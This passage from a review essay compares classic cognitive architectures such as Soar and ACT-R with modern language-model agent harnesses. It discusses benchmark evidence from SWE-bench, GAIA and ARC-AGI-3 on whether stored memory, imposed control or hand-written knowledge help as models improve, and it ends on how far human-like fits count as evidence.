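1. It fills in a prompt template with the task, the object and its location, and collects several likely answers from the model.
2. It simulates using each answer. It checks that it can understand the sentence, that it can see every object the sentence mentions, and that its arm can do what the answer requires.
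3. If an answer fails, it tells the model why, for example that it cannot see a cabinet, and collects new answers.
4. It asks a model to choose the most reasonable of the surviving answers.
5. It can also ask the user to confirm the choice with a yes or no.
6. It plans how to reach the goal, and Soar's learning mechanism stores the result so that the robot needs neither the plan nor the model next time.

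The researchers compared this with simply asking the model through a template. Without any help from a user, the share of goals the robot achieved rose in all three tasks:

| Task | Objects | Template only | STARS | Answers the robot could not have used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tidy a kitchen | 35 | 52.5% | 77.5% | Over 70% |
| Store groceries | 15 | 66.7% | 94.4% | 58% |
| Organise an office | 12 | 35.7% | 92.9% | 85% |

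Checking the answers produced most of the gain in the kitchen and office tasks. Collecting more answers without checking them did not help, and in the office task the score fell to 21.4%. Most of the remaining failures in the kitchen came from missing context, because the robot could not tell a clean mug from a dirty one. When the researchers specified that dishes left out were dirty, the score rose to 92.5%.

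With a user confirming goals, the robot completed every task. In the kitchen, the user had to supply 127 words, compared with 403 with template prompts. When told to do each task again, the robot completed them all without calling the model. The first attempt, however, used about three times as much text from the model as template prompts did in the kitchen, and nearly six times as much in the office.

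These results are good for the method but have limits. All the tests were in simulation, and the second attempt tested whether the robot remembered a task it had already done, not whether it could apply the lesson to other tasks. The models were GPT-3 and GPT-4, and a current model would probably give fewer unusable answers for the checks to catch. The checks also establish only that the robot can act on an answer, so the user still has to say whether the cereal belongs in the cupboard or the pantry.

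### Rules that a model writes

In *CogRec*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use impasses in Soar to trigger calls to a language model, DeepSeek-V3. Their agent recommends films and local businesses, and starts with about 500 rules written by the model. When two rules suggest different films and nothing settles the tie, Soar sends the model the user's history, the candidates and the reason for the impasse. The model picks a film and lists its reasons. A converter turns these reasons into the conditions of a new rule, which the chunking step stores.

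On three public datasets, CogRec beat the best competing system by 4.1% to 9.1% in relative terms, depending on the measure, though the absolute gains were small. On the MovieLens data, CogRec's top ten recommendations included the film a person chose next in 31.2% of cases, compared with 29.6% for the best competitor and 29.0% for DeepSeek-V3 alone. Soar alone reached 5.1%, but it had only about 20 hand-written rules. Calls to the model fell as the agent gained rules, then settled at a low level. With chunking switched off, calls stayed high and accuracy dropped almost to that of the model alone.

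That ablation is the best evidence that the stored rules have an effect. But CogRec takes a rule's conditions from the model's explanation, not from a trace of Soar's own reasoning. Hu and colleagues explain how they convert an answer into a rule but describe no test of whether the answer is true, so a bad explanation could become a permanent rule. Their example of a learned rule is also very general. It proposes any film in a genre the user likes, so an agent with two cyberpunk films to choose from would be stuck again.

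*NL2GenSym* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds such a test by running the rules in Soar. One model writes the rules from a plain-language description of a puzzle, and a second model reads the record of the run and suggests improvements to the first. The puzzles are water-jug problems, such as measuring out 1 litre with a 5-litre and a 3-litre jug. The system produced working rules more than 86% of the time, and its solutions took on average 1.98 times as many decision cycles as the best possible ones.

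The water jug puzzle is a favourable case, though, because it has a clear right answer, so Soar can detect when a rule works, and because the models could consult a library that included water jug rules from Soar's own website. This test doesn't show whether the method works for a task without published solutions.

Others would use the model as a memory. *Large Language Models and Cognitive Science* (2024) describes a proposal by Joshi and Ustun to have Soar and Sigma query a language model instead of looking up a stored fact. In the robot design of *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025), the model also translates between a person's words and Soar's symbols.

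ACT-R has fewer measured results of this kind. *Enabling High-Level Machine Reasoning* uses an ACT-R model of counting to show how a language model could help researchers write such models faster. *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (2026) examines language models as translators for both architectures. LLM-ACTR instead uses ACT-R's record of how it makes decisions to train a language model further.

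### A town of generative agents

In 2023, Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford and Google ran an experiment on believable characters that made memory a standard part of language agents. They put 25 characters, each run by a language model, in a simulated town, where the characters cooked breakfast, went to work and talked to one another. Each character had a list of everything it had observed, written in ordinary sentences, and three processes used the list.

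The first was retrieval. The list of memories soon became too long for a prompt, so the agent scored each memory on how recently it had last come up, how important the model judged it, and how relevant it was to the current situation. Each score ran from 0 to 1, and the agent added the three. If somebody asks a café owner what to buy today, the memory of wiping a table ten minutes ago might score 1.0 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.3. The memory of deciding two days ago to hold a party might score 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.1, so the agent would retrieve the party first. The formula resembles ACT-R's activation but is cruder, since it ignores how often the agent has used a memory.

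The second process was reflection. When enough important events had accumulated, typically two or three times a day, the model drew general conclusions from them, such as that a neighbour was devoted to research. The agent saved these conclusions alongside the observations. Sumers and colleagues describe this in CoALA's terms as turning episodic memories into semantic ones. The third process was planning. The agent drew up a rough plan for the day, broke it into smaller steps, and revised it when something unexpected happened.

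Park and colleagues tested the design by interviewing the characters. They asked 100 people to rank the answers of the full agent, of versions with parts removed, and of human crowd workers writing in character. They converted the rankings into ratings with a method designed for ranking video-game players:

| Version | Rating |
| --- | --- |
| Full agent | 29.89 |
| Without reflection | 26.88 |
| Without reflection or planning | 25.64 |
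| Human crowd workers | 22.95 |
| Without memory, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

Each process therefore made the characters more believable. This is weaker evidence that they were competent. The characters spread news of a Valentine's Day party that one of them had planned, and five turned up at the right time. But they sometimes walked in on each other in a one-person bathroom, because they assumed a dormitory bathroom would have room for several people.

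Later work went in two directions. Altera's Project Sid (2024) ran groups of up to about 1,000 agents in Minecraft. Each agent had many modules running at once and a narrow central controller that broadcast its decisions to the others, much like LIDA's workspace. Park's group instead simulated real people, interviewing 1,052 Americans for two hours each in 2024 and building an agent from each transcript. The agents matched the participants' answers to a standard social survey 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. These agents needed much less architecture than those in the town, because the interviews supplied most of the information they needed. The study measured how well the agents predicted a person's opinions, which a system could do well without being able to plan a person's day.

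### LeCun's design and its built-in discomfort

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a different combination of learning and design in 2022. He doubts that predicting text can produce a good understanding of the physical world, so his design has no language model at its centre. It has six modules, most of which learn:

- Perception estimates the current state of the world.
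- The world model predicts what would happen after a possible action.
- The cost module rates how bad a state is for the agent.
- The actor proposes actions.
- Short-term memory keeps track of states and their costs.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules to the task at hand.

To plan, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the outcome, and the cost module rates it. The actor changes the sequence until the predicted cost is low. The agent then carries out the first action or two and plans again.

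The cost module has two parts. The designer fixes the intrinsic cost, which measures immediate discomfort, such as pain, hunger or a lack of anything new to learn. The critic learns from experience to predict future discomfort. LeCun expects emotions to follow from this arrangement. For example, if a robot carried a tray towards a staircase, its world model might predict a fall and its critic a high cost, so the robot would slow down before anything hurt. LeCun would regard this as something like fear.

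EMA's designers listed the appraisals that produce fear, but LeCun's agent would learn to make the prediction itself. The agent's built-in discomforts are closer to MicroPsi's needs and are open to the same objection.

LeCun's group at Meta has built some of the design, including world models that predict an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every pixel. It trained V-JEPA 2 (2025) on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. In laboratories absent from its training data, robot arms using the model picked up unfamiliar objects and put them down where a picture of the goal showed, succeeding 65–80% of the time. The system predicted the results of various movements and chose the one whose result was closest to the picture.

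V-JEPA 2 planned its actions only to minimize the distance to a goal picture. It had no built-in discomfort, critic or configurator, so it tested LeCun's ideas about prediction and planning but not his ideas about emotion. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs to develop world models further.

### Which old mechanisms have carried over

By mid-2026, many language agents had memories, planners and schedulers. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* examines how closely these match the components of the same name in older cognitive architectures. It compares ten of those architectures with eight general platforms for building agents and 42 specialised systems, all dated no later than July 26, 2026.

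The comparison distinguishes having a component from using it as the original architecture did. A platform that saves its state has something like Soar's working memory, but it resembles Soar further only if a failure automatically opens a substate. The review grades each mechanism from 0, for a shared idea, to 4, for a mechanism that changes its own future behaviour based on results.

Many mechanisms score 3 or 4 in at least one system. Some agents learn which memories to keep. Others choose how to recover based on the type of error, build reusable skills from experience, or ask for help when uncertain. Most of their designers seem to have arrived at these ideas independently. The most faithful copies are in separate research systems that each have one or two of the mechanisms, while the general platforms mostly provide places where a designer could add them.

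Five combinations are missing:

| Older source | What no reviewed system combines |
| --- | --- |
| ACT-R | One calculation that links how easily a memory comes up, how long it takes to fetch and how useful it will be for the next action |
| Soar | A specific type of failure that opens a protected workspace, returns a solution and turns it into a rule with the right conditions |
| LIDA | Competition for a small workspace, a broadcast of the winner, and learning from the results which content to admit |
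| Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents and MIDCA | A lasting commitment to a goal, clear conditions for reconsidering it, and the power to change method partway without changing the goal |
| EPIC and Sigma | A measure of uncertainty that follows a decision through every stage and determines how much time and checking it gets, and when to interrupt or stop |

BDI agents keep a chosen intention until some condition for dropping it is met, and MIDCA monitors its own reasoning. If an agent with both abilities had spent three hours on a failing approach to a software bug, it could abandon the approach without forgetting which bug it was supposed to fix.

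The review originally listed a sixth gap in how agents use stored skills. An agent should judge whether a skill fits the task, check each step, repair small failures and return to full planning if the repairs fail. The reviewers removed this gap after finding that a system called GraSP already did all of this, which shows how quickly such a list can go out of date.

"Missing" also means missing from the systems reviewed, which do not include CogRec or the tidying robot. Both get their learning mechanism from Soar itself. The method favours gaps of this kind, because the reviewers kept a combination only if some modern system already had each of its pieces.

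One person assigned the grades, so the reviewers treat them as provisional until a second person has repeated the work. Each grade describes the closest match they found and does not measure how common a mechanism is. The reviewers also don't claim that any of the five combinations would improve an agent, because a mechanism that explains how people behave may only add overhead to a program. They propose testing each combination by adding it to an existing agent and comparing it with the best current alternative, using the same model, tools and budget. The workspace, for example, would fail if learning what to admit did no better than picking the few most relevant items.

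## Does designed structure still help as models improve?

Researchers disagree about whether a harness will keep helping as better models are put into it. Those who favor designed structure expect explicit memory and control to remain useful, because even a strong model loses information that isn't stored and can pursue a bad plan for hours. Those who accept Sutton's bitter lesson expect each new model to do unaided what the previous one needed a harness for, so that the gain shrinks with every release and a harness built for an old model eventually hinders a new one.

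The evidence looks contradictory partly because "structure" can mean different things. A harness can store information the model would otherwise lose, such as a record of what an agent tried an hour ago. It can control the model's behavior, for example by making it write a plan before it acts. It can also contain knowledge that people wrote by hand, like TacAir-Soar's rules about flying. Most harnesses mix these, and most studies vary them together.

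### The same model in different harnesses

Many of the comparisons come from software engineering. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent has to fix a real bug reported in an open-source project. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on the public leaderboard, the best and worst harnesses for a single model were 19.4 percentage points apart. Claude models in a single harness were 22.8 points apart, so the harness mattered almost as much as the model.

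On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the harness seems to matter even more. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in one standard harness, while Claude Opus 4.5's score differed by 9.5 points between that harness and Anthropic's own, Claude Code. But this comparison depends on which models are chosen, because leading models released around the same time tend to score closer together than models released at different times. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that in mini-SWE-agent, a very simple harness, the SWE-bench score rose from 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8% with Opus 4.5.

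Adding structure often makes an agent perform worse. The company Vercel cut its agent's tools from 15 to 2, and the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a harness made for software work and 34% in a general-purpose one. The survey concludes that a harness's complexity does not predict how well it works, and that the design of the few tools the model uses matters more.

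### Do the gains shrink?

Hu and his co-authors tested this with ten Qwen and DeepSeek models of varying strength. They ran each model in mini-SWE-agent and in OpenCode, a full commercial-style harness, on 300 bug repairs, 70 jobs writing a whole program, and 54 practical jobs in an existing code repository. On bug repair, the complex harness helped weak models most. The leaderboard has the same pattern. OpenHands, another elaborate harness, beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 with a stronger model.

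On the two open-ended kinds of task the pattern reversed, and only the stronger models benefited much from the complex harness. Hu and colleagues suggest that bug repairs follow a fairly fixed routine, so a harness mostly makes up for what a weak model lacks, whereas a large open-ended job lets a strong model use the extra machinery. The samples for the open-ended tasks are small; with 54 jobs, each one is worth nearly 2 points. The researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning and cut the step limit for program writing from 1,000 to 300, so the strongest models did not perform at their best.

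Before collecting data for *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), independent researcher Jason Starace registered the prediction that stronger models would depend less on the harness. Five models answered 139 questions from GAIA, a test of general-assistant work such as browsing the web and reading files, with three attempts at each question. Every model ran in three designs: a single loop that alternates between thinking and acting; a team with a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress; and a planner that writes a complete plan for a separate executor.

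The prediction held, at best, only on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst designs was 23 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, and 13, 6 and 4 points for the three flagship models. It failed on the harder questions, where the largest gap, after Starace excluded runs damaged by a software fault, was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Claude model in the study. The two structured designs beat the simple loop for Opus and Sonnet, but the planner-actor-rater team did not beat it for the Google and OpenAI models, so the model's family mattered more than its strength.

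The simple loop also used a simulated web browser, while the structured designs used a search tool, so the 28 points may partly reflect the search tool rather than the planning. The software fault mainly affected the structured designs, and Starace had to decide how to count those runs. The study is good evidence that harness effects can stay large in strong models, but much weaker evidence that imposed control causes them.

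In *HarnessX* (2026), a language model repeatedly revised the harnesses of other models. The weakest model, Qwen3.5-9B, usually gained the most. It gained 44 points on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, from a starting score of 53%, and 17 points on GAIA, from 20.3%. GPT-5.4 gained nothing on GAIA because the fixes for some failures conflicted with the fixes for others. On a customer-service test, GPT-5.4 gained 14.5 points and Qwen only 1.1, but Qwen had started at 93.5%.

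As that last result suggests, gains in points have to shrink in all these comparisons as scores approach 100%. A harness that prevents half of a model's failures adds 25 points to a model that scores 50% but only 5 points to one that scores 90%, although it is equally useful to both. The share of failures removed is therefore a better test of whether harnesses help less as models improve, but few of these studies measure it.

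*Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) found that an optimised harness could raise an agent's success rate on first attempts but leave it less able to solve harder problems than it was in the original harness. In a hypothetical example, suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent succeeds in 60% of its attempts at easy tasks and 10% of its attempts at hard ones. If tuning the harness changes these rates to 90% and 0%, the average rises from 35% to 45%. But the tuned agent can no longer solve any hard tasks, whereas the original agent would solve a hard task about two times in three if given ten attempts.

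Structure plausibly helps most when a model is good enough to use it but not yet good enough to do without it, which would reconcile these findings. Very small models fit this explanation too. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), a minimal harness could do worse than simply asking a model with 2 to 3 billion weights. If the explanation is right, the tasks where structure helps get harder as models improve, and both camps can find studies that support them. None of these studies was designed to test this explanation.

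### Which parts of a harness help

To test each component separately, Hu's group built NanoHarness, a version of mini-SWE-agent whose components they could switch on one at a time, and ran it on 200 program-writing tasks. Two components gave the steadiest gains. One was a set of tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files, which replaced typed commands. The other was a set of helper agents designed for this kind of task, which studied how the target program behaved, compared its output with the new program's, and reviewed the work before submission.

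Dividing the work among helpers by general stage, such as design, coding and testing, could lower the score, as could compressing the agent's history once it grew long. With all the components together, the agent scored 7.4 points higher than mini-SWE-agent using Qwen3.7-Max and 6.2 points higher using DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In Park's simulated town, by contrast, removing any component made the characters less believable, but those characters ran on a much weaker model and were judged on believability rather than coding performance.

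The useful helpers contain hand-written knowledge, since somebody had to know that comparing outputs is a good way to check a reimplemented program. This modestly supports the designers' case. But the helpers are also the kind of structure Sutton warns about, because a different type of task would need different ones.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The interactive games of ARC-AGI-3 are the clearest test of storage. An agent sees a grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions, and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, scores an agent by comparing how many actions it takes on each level with a human baseline, the median among people who completed that level. A score of 100% means the agent matched or beat the baseline on every level of every game.

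In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 scored only 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 4.7 only 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. OpenAI was puzzled that the score was still so low, because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes what the company found when it examined the standard harness.

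The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some short notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI reran the public games, keeping the reasoning and replacing deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises the old part of the record and continues. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons between companies fair.

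When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize ran it both ways on a set of games that it does not publish. In the standard harness, Astra received everything it needed to solve each game but kept only the notes that it chose to write down. In the other, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, the hidden reasoning carried over from one request to the next and compaction handled long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and the cost of the whole run at each setting for how much the model reasons:

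| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

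The famous figures of 62.7% and 99.9% compare the best run in each harness. With both at maximum effort, the figures are 62.7% and 98.6%. With the adapter, Astra was also about 3.7 times faster, and it used about half as many tokens (the units of text that models process) on games solved in both harnesses.

The bottom row shows a surprising result: with its reasoning effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter, far above its best standard score. That setting should leave little hidden reasoning to preserve, so the way the adapter handles a long conversation probably matters a good deal by itself. ARC Prize changed both the handling of long conversations and the preservation of reasoning at once, so we can't tell from its runs how much each contributed. Oddly, low effort did worse than none in the standard runs. Perhaps a model without hidden reasoning does more of its reasoning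 in the notes, which the standard harness keeps.

The adapter contains no knowledge of the games and no method for playing them, so the gap comes from what is stored. One could fairly object that this is hardly designed structure, since OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained and the standard harness handicaps them by removing it. But the weights do not hold what happened earlier in the game, so something outside them must, as working memory does in Soar. Unlike Soar's working memory, Astra's stored reasoning is unreadable to anyone outside OpenAI.

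Newer models have not closed the gap. ARC Prize published its 2026 results on December 4, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports standard scores for three of them. The adapter score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results* page, which does not label the run, but it is far too high to be the standard one:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
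| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |

Learners can point out that the gap between adapter and standard scores narrowed from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, and that Fable 5.2 needs the adapter least, so models may be getting better at choosing what to write down. They can also cite the standard scores of OpenAI's models, which rose from 0.43% to 62.7% in a few months, a larger difference than any gap in the table. But the adapter scores have reached the ceiling, so the gap can now only shrink, and researchers can learn little more from ARC-AGI-3 about how much storage helps the best models.

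### A method that the next model did without

ARC-AGI-3 is also a rare case where imposed control has been tested on two generations of model. In July, Guanning Zeng and a team from Impossible Research and two universities released Schema, a harness that requires a model to write the game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far, and plan its moves inside the program. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.3% in the standard harness and 38.3% with its reasoning kept.

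A prescribed method seems to have added 57 points on top of storage. The true figure is probably smaller, because Zeng and colleagues reran, at a higher reasoning effort, every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, and because anyone designing a harness can play the public games first. Even so, these factors are unlikely to explain all of such a large gain.

Two months later, Astra did something similar without Schema. It kept notes on object positions, the rules it had worked out and its unfinished plans, in a compact, code-like shorthand of its own. When ARC Prize put it in another harness, where it could run code, it wrote a program to solve a maze game, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what it saw. Nobody told it to work this way. With only the adapter, it scored 99.9%.

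Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbols, called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), though he also wrote that the key question is how robust the ability is. He has a point about symbols, but the result counts against the claim that people must design the symbolic part, because Astra's symbolic part came from training.

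Something similar happened on ARC-AGI-2, where the task is to infer a hidden rule from a few pairs of before-and-after grids and apply it to a new grid. In December 2025, according to ARC Prize, the best verified score was 54%, achieved by a system from the company Poetiq that made Gemini 3 Pro refine its answers repeatedly, at $30 per task. The best model without such a system scored 37.6%, at $2.20 per task. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 89.2%, so the advantage of the designed loop lasted about six months.

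Designed structure may stay useful longer where people cannot use the best model. The ARC Prize contest bars internet access and limits computing power, so entrants run smaller models. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry built on an openly available Qwen model that scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. In the games, its agents saved confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts in files that outlast the model's context. Frieder credits the combination of many design and training choices, not any single component. The contest's paper prize went to Alexis Fox and co-authors, whose design stores the complete history of what a model has seen and done, lets the model search it with code, and leaves control to the model.

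### AlexNot: how far hand-built knowledge gets

AlexNot, a program Case and Danger built for ARC-AGI-2, is a useful test of hand-written knowledge because it has no neural network and little else to rely on. For each puzzle it looks for a short program that turns every "before" grid into its "after" grid. It scores each candidate on its errors and length, on the theory that the simplest accurate program is most likely to be the real rule. It keeps a population of candidates, varies the better ones and scores the new versions. Hand-written pattern-matchers for basic ideas such as movement, counting and sameness suggest which changes to try.

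Its 13.33% on the public evaluation took about 30 seconds of an ordinary processor and $0.000035 per puzzle. These are the scores around it on ARC-AGI-2, though they come from different sets of puzzles in the series:

| System | Score |
| --- | --- |
| AlexNot alone | 13.33% |
| NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest | 24.03% |
| AlexNot combined with NVARC | 31.53% |
| A network with 76 million weights, trained from scratch | 35.69% |
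| Winner of the 2026 contest | 91.25% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% |
| GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |

Case and Danger take the combined score as evidence that neural and symbolic methods work better together than apart. That is probably true for systems of that strength, though part of the 7.5-point difference from NVARC may come from the change of puzzles. But learned systems gained far more in the following year. Faisal reports that a network tiny by current standards now does better than the combination, and GPT-6.2 solves about seven times as many puzzles as AlexNot. Adding AlexNot to GPT-6.2 would help only if AlexNot solved some of the 4% that GPT-6.2 misses, and a simple search is unlikely to solve those.

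AlexNot's main advantage is its price, since Opus 4.5 cost about 60,000 times as much per puzzle in late 2025. People can also read the program it finds, and Case and Danger value that readability at least as much as the score. They do not propose a return to purely symbolic AI.

### What would settle the rest

Of the three kinds of structure, storage has the best support. It helped every strong model that ARC Prize tested with and without it, and it lowered costs. Storage helps by keeping information. This may be why compaction improved the ARC-AGI-3 scores, since its summaries replaced text that the harness would have deleted, and why compression could hurt program writing, where summaries may have replaced details that the agent still needed. Hand-written knowledge has the weakest support, except as a cheap aid to weak systems or as advice about one type of task. The evidence on control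 is mixed, and Schema, the case that most clearly separated control from storage, favours the learners.

An easy first step would be to rerun the Soar robot's kitchen-tidying test with a current model in place of GPT-3 and GPT-4, both with and without the robot's checks on the model's answers. If the robot did as well without the checks, they had been compensating for a weak model. Failures caused by missing context, such as the dirty mugs, would remain with or without the checks.

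A full answer needs an experiment that switches storage, control and hand-written knowledge on and off separately, which makes eight versions of an agent. Running all eight on four successive generations of model, with 200 new tasks and three attempts at each, would take 19,200 runs, about three times as many as Starace completed. Every version would need the same tools and budget, and the tasks would have to be hard enough that the newest model still fails about half of them. Designers predict that imposed control will keep removing a similar share of failures in each generation, while learners predict that the share will fall towards zero. The five combinations of older mechanisms that *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* proposes to test could also be run on successive generations, since a gain with one model doesn't show that the next will gain too.

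External storage might also turn out to be temporary. If Sutton is right that agents should learn continuously, a model could eventually absorb its experience into its weights and need no files. To test this, researchers could teach two copies of a model 50 tasks in sequence, with one copy writing notes and the other updating its weights, and then test both on all 50. At present the copy with notes would probably do better, because training on new tasks can damage older skills.

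## Does behaving like a person show that an architecture is general?

Experiments that add or remove structure measure whether a design helps an agent finish its tasks. Researchers who copy the human mind also use their models' human-like behavior, including pauses and mistakes, as evidence. People have general intelligence, so a design that works the way people do should have it too.

Behaving like a person shows that an architecture is general only if it matches people in whatever makes them general. A program that can only add could exactly reproduce human addition times and errors without being general. The strength of human-like behavior as evidence depends on how easily the model could have failed to match people, and on whether the traits it reproduces have anything to do with generality.

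### Matching behaviour

Schatz, Jones and Laird (2022), in *Modeling the Remote Associates Test as Retrievals from Semantic Memory*, modelled a word puzzle in Soar. A person sees three words, such as "swiss", "cake" and "cottage", and has to think of a fourth that goes with all of them, in this case "cheese". The model treats the puzzle as a search of semantic memory, where links of different strengths join the words:

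1. The three words activate the words they have links to, in proportion to the strength of each link.
2. The model recalls the most active word.
3. If that word has a link with all three, the model gives it as the answer.
4. If not, the model blocks that word and tries again, up to a set number of attempts. After that, it guesses.

Given "dew", "comb" and "bee", the model first recalls "mountain" because of its strong link to "dew" (0.37). It then recalls "hair" and "brush" from "comb", and "sting" from "bee" (0.15). "Honey" comes fifth, with three links that add up to only 0.14, but it passes the test in step 3.

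The human results come from a 2003 study by Bowden and Jung-Beeman. On average, people solved about 33 of 144 puzzles with 7 seconds for each and 44 with 15 seconds. Schatz and colleagues sorted the puzzles into 12 groups of 12, from hardest to easiest for people, and counted how many the model solved in each group. They measured the match with R², the share of the variation in the human results that the model accounts for. The best version of the model reached 0.98 for the 15-second results and 0.90 for the 7-second results.

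The 0.98 describes 12 averages, and it is the best result from many versions. The researchers tried five sources of word links and, for each, chose the number of attempts that gave the smallest error. These are the results for 15 seconds:

| Source of the word links | Attempts | R² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google Books | 4 | 0.65 |
| A collection of American texts | 3 | 0.68 |
| University of South Florida word associations | 5 | 0.78 |
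| Human Brain Cloud, an online word game | 3 | 0.88 |
| Small World of Words, a word-association study | 8 | 0.91 |
| Small World of Words, with random noise in recall | 6 | 0.98 |

The search contributes to the match, because when Schatz and colleagues made all the Small World of Words links equally strong, R² fell from 0.91 to 0.68. But much of the match comes from the links, which people supplied in the last four rows. For the 7-second results, the researchers also tried a rule with no search, which counts a puzzle as solved if all three words have a link to the answer. With the Human Brain Cloud links, this rule's R² was 0.84, against 0.83 for the Soar model without noise. The Soar model came much closer to the number of puzzles people solved, but was no better at predicting which groups of puzzles were hard.

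*A Functional Model of Sensemaking in a Neurocognitive Architecture* (Lebiere, Pirolli and colleagues, 2013) tested ACT-R on a wider range of behaviour. Its six tasks imitate the work of an intelligence analyst. Participants look at a map of past events and estimate how likely it is that each of up to four groups caused a new one. In the later tasks they receive clues with rules, such as that intercepted chatter makes one group seven times as likely as each of the others.

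People's probability estimates are sometimes too even and sometimes too extreme. Suppose the evidence justifies 70% for one group and 10% for each of three others. Someone who answers 40%, 20%, 20% and 20% has stayed too close to an even split, which is an anchoring bias. Someone who answers 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% has moved too far from it, which Lebiere and colleagues count as confirmation bias. The ACT-R model often shows an anchoring bias because it estimates by blending similar cases from memory, which tends to pull its answers towards the middle.

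Across the tasks, the model's R² for the size of these biases was 0.645 among 45 employees of the research organisation MITRE. Lebiere and colleagues then ran the same model, unchanged, on new material and compared it with 103 students whose results had not been available when they built it. The R² was 0.591, which is much better evidence than the 0.98 for the word puzzle because nobody could have adjusted the model to suit the students.

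Even so, the model failed in some ways that the overall figure does not show. In the fifth task, the model and the students both averaged 84.5 out of 100 for closeness to the ideal estimates, but the R² across trials was zero. The model correctly predicted the students' average performance but not which trials they would find difficult. The six tasks are also variations on a single map exercise.

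### What a good fit is worth

In *How persuasive is a good fit?*, Roberts and Pashler argued that psychologists were wrong to believe theories just because they fitted the data closely. They said a reader also needs to know which outcomes the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those outcomes out, and whether any other outcome was likely.

Suppose a theory of memory predicts that people will recall 70% of a list, and they do. This is weak evidence for the theory if different settings of it could have produced anything from 10% to 95%, if the experiment was so imprecise that the true figure could be anywhere from 50% to 90%, or if every sensible theory would have predicted about 70%.

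The Soar word-puzzle model has some of this flexibility. More noise makes it solve fewer puzzles, but more attempts make up for that. With the Human Brain Cloud links, three attempts at a noise level of 0.5, four at 1.0 and six at 1.5 all gave an R² of 0.93 or 0.94 for 15 seconds. The data therefore can't show how noisy human recall is. Modellers can also vary the strategy they give an architecture. *A Cognitive Modeling Approach to Strategy Formation in Dynamic Decision Making* compares 18 ACT-R models of a single task.

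Different architectures can fit the same result, too. ACT-R uses thinly spread activation to explain why people are slower on some sentences, such as "A hippie was in the park". *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (2026) describes a Soar model that produces the delay by using extra decision cycles when several memories match. We can't determine from the slowdown alone which mechanism people have.

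Joseph Rodgers and David Rowe defended good fits as evidence for a theory, citing six theories, including Kepler's, that they believed had gained support this way. *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)* answers that in Kepler's case and the two others from outside psychology, it was clear which results the theory ruled out, so the data could easily have contradicted it. Both sides could accept that standard, and it gives ACT-R's modellers a good reply, because data can contradict their theory too.

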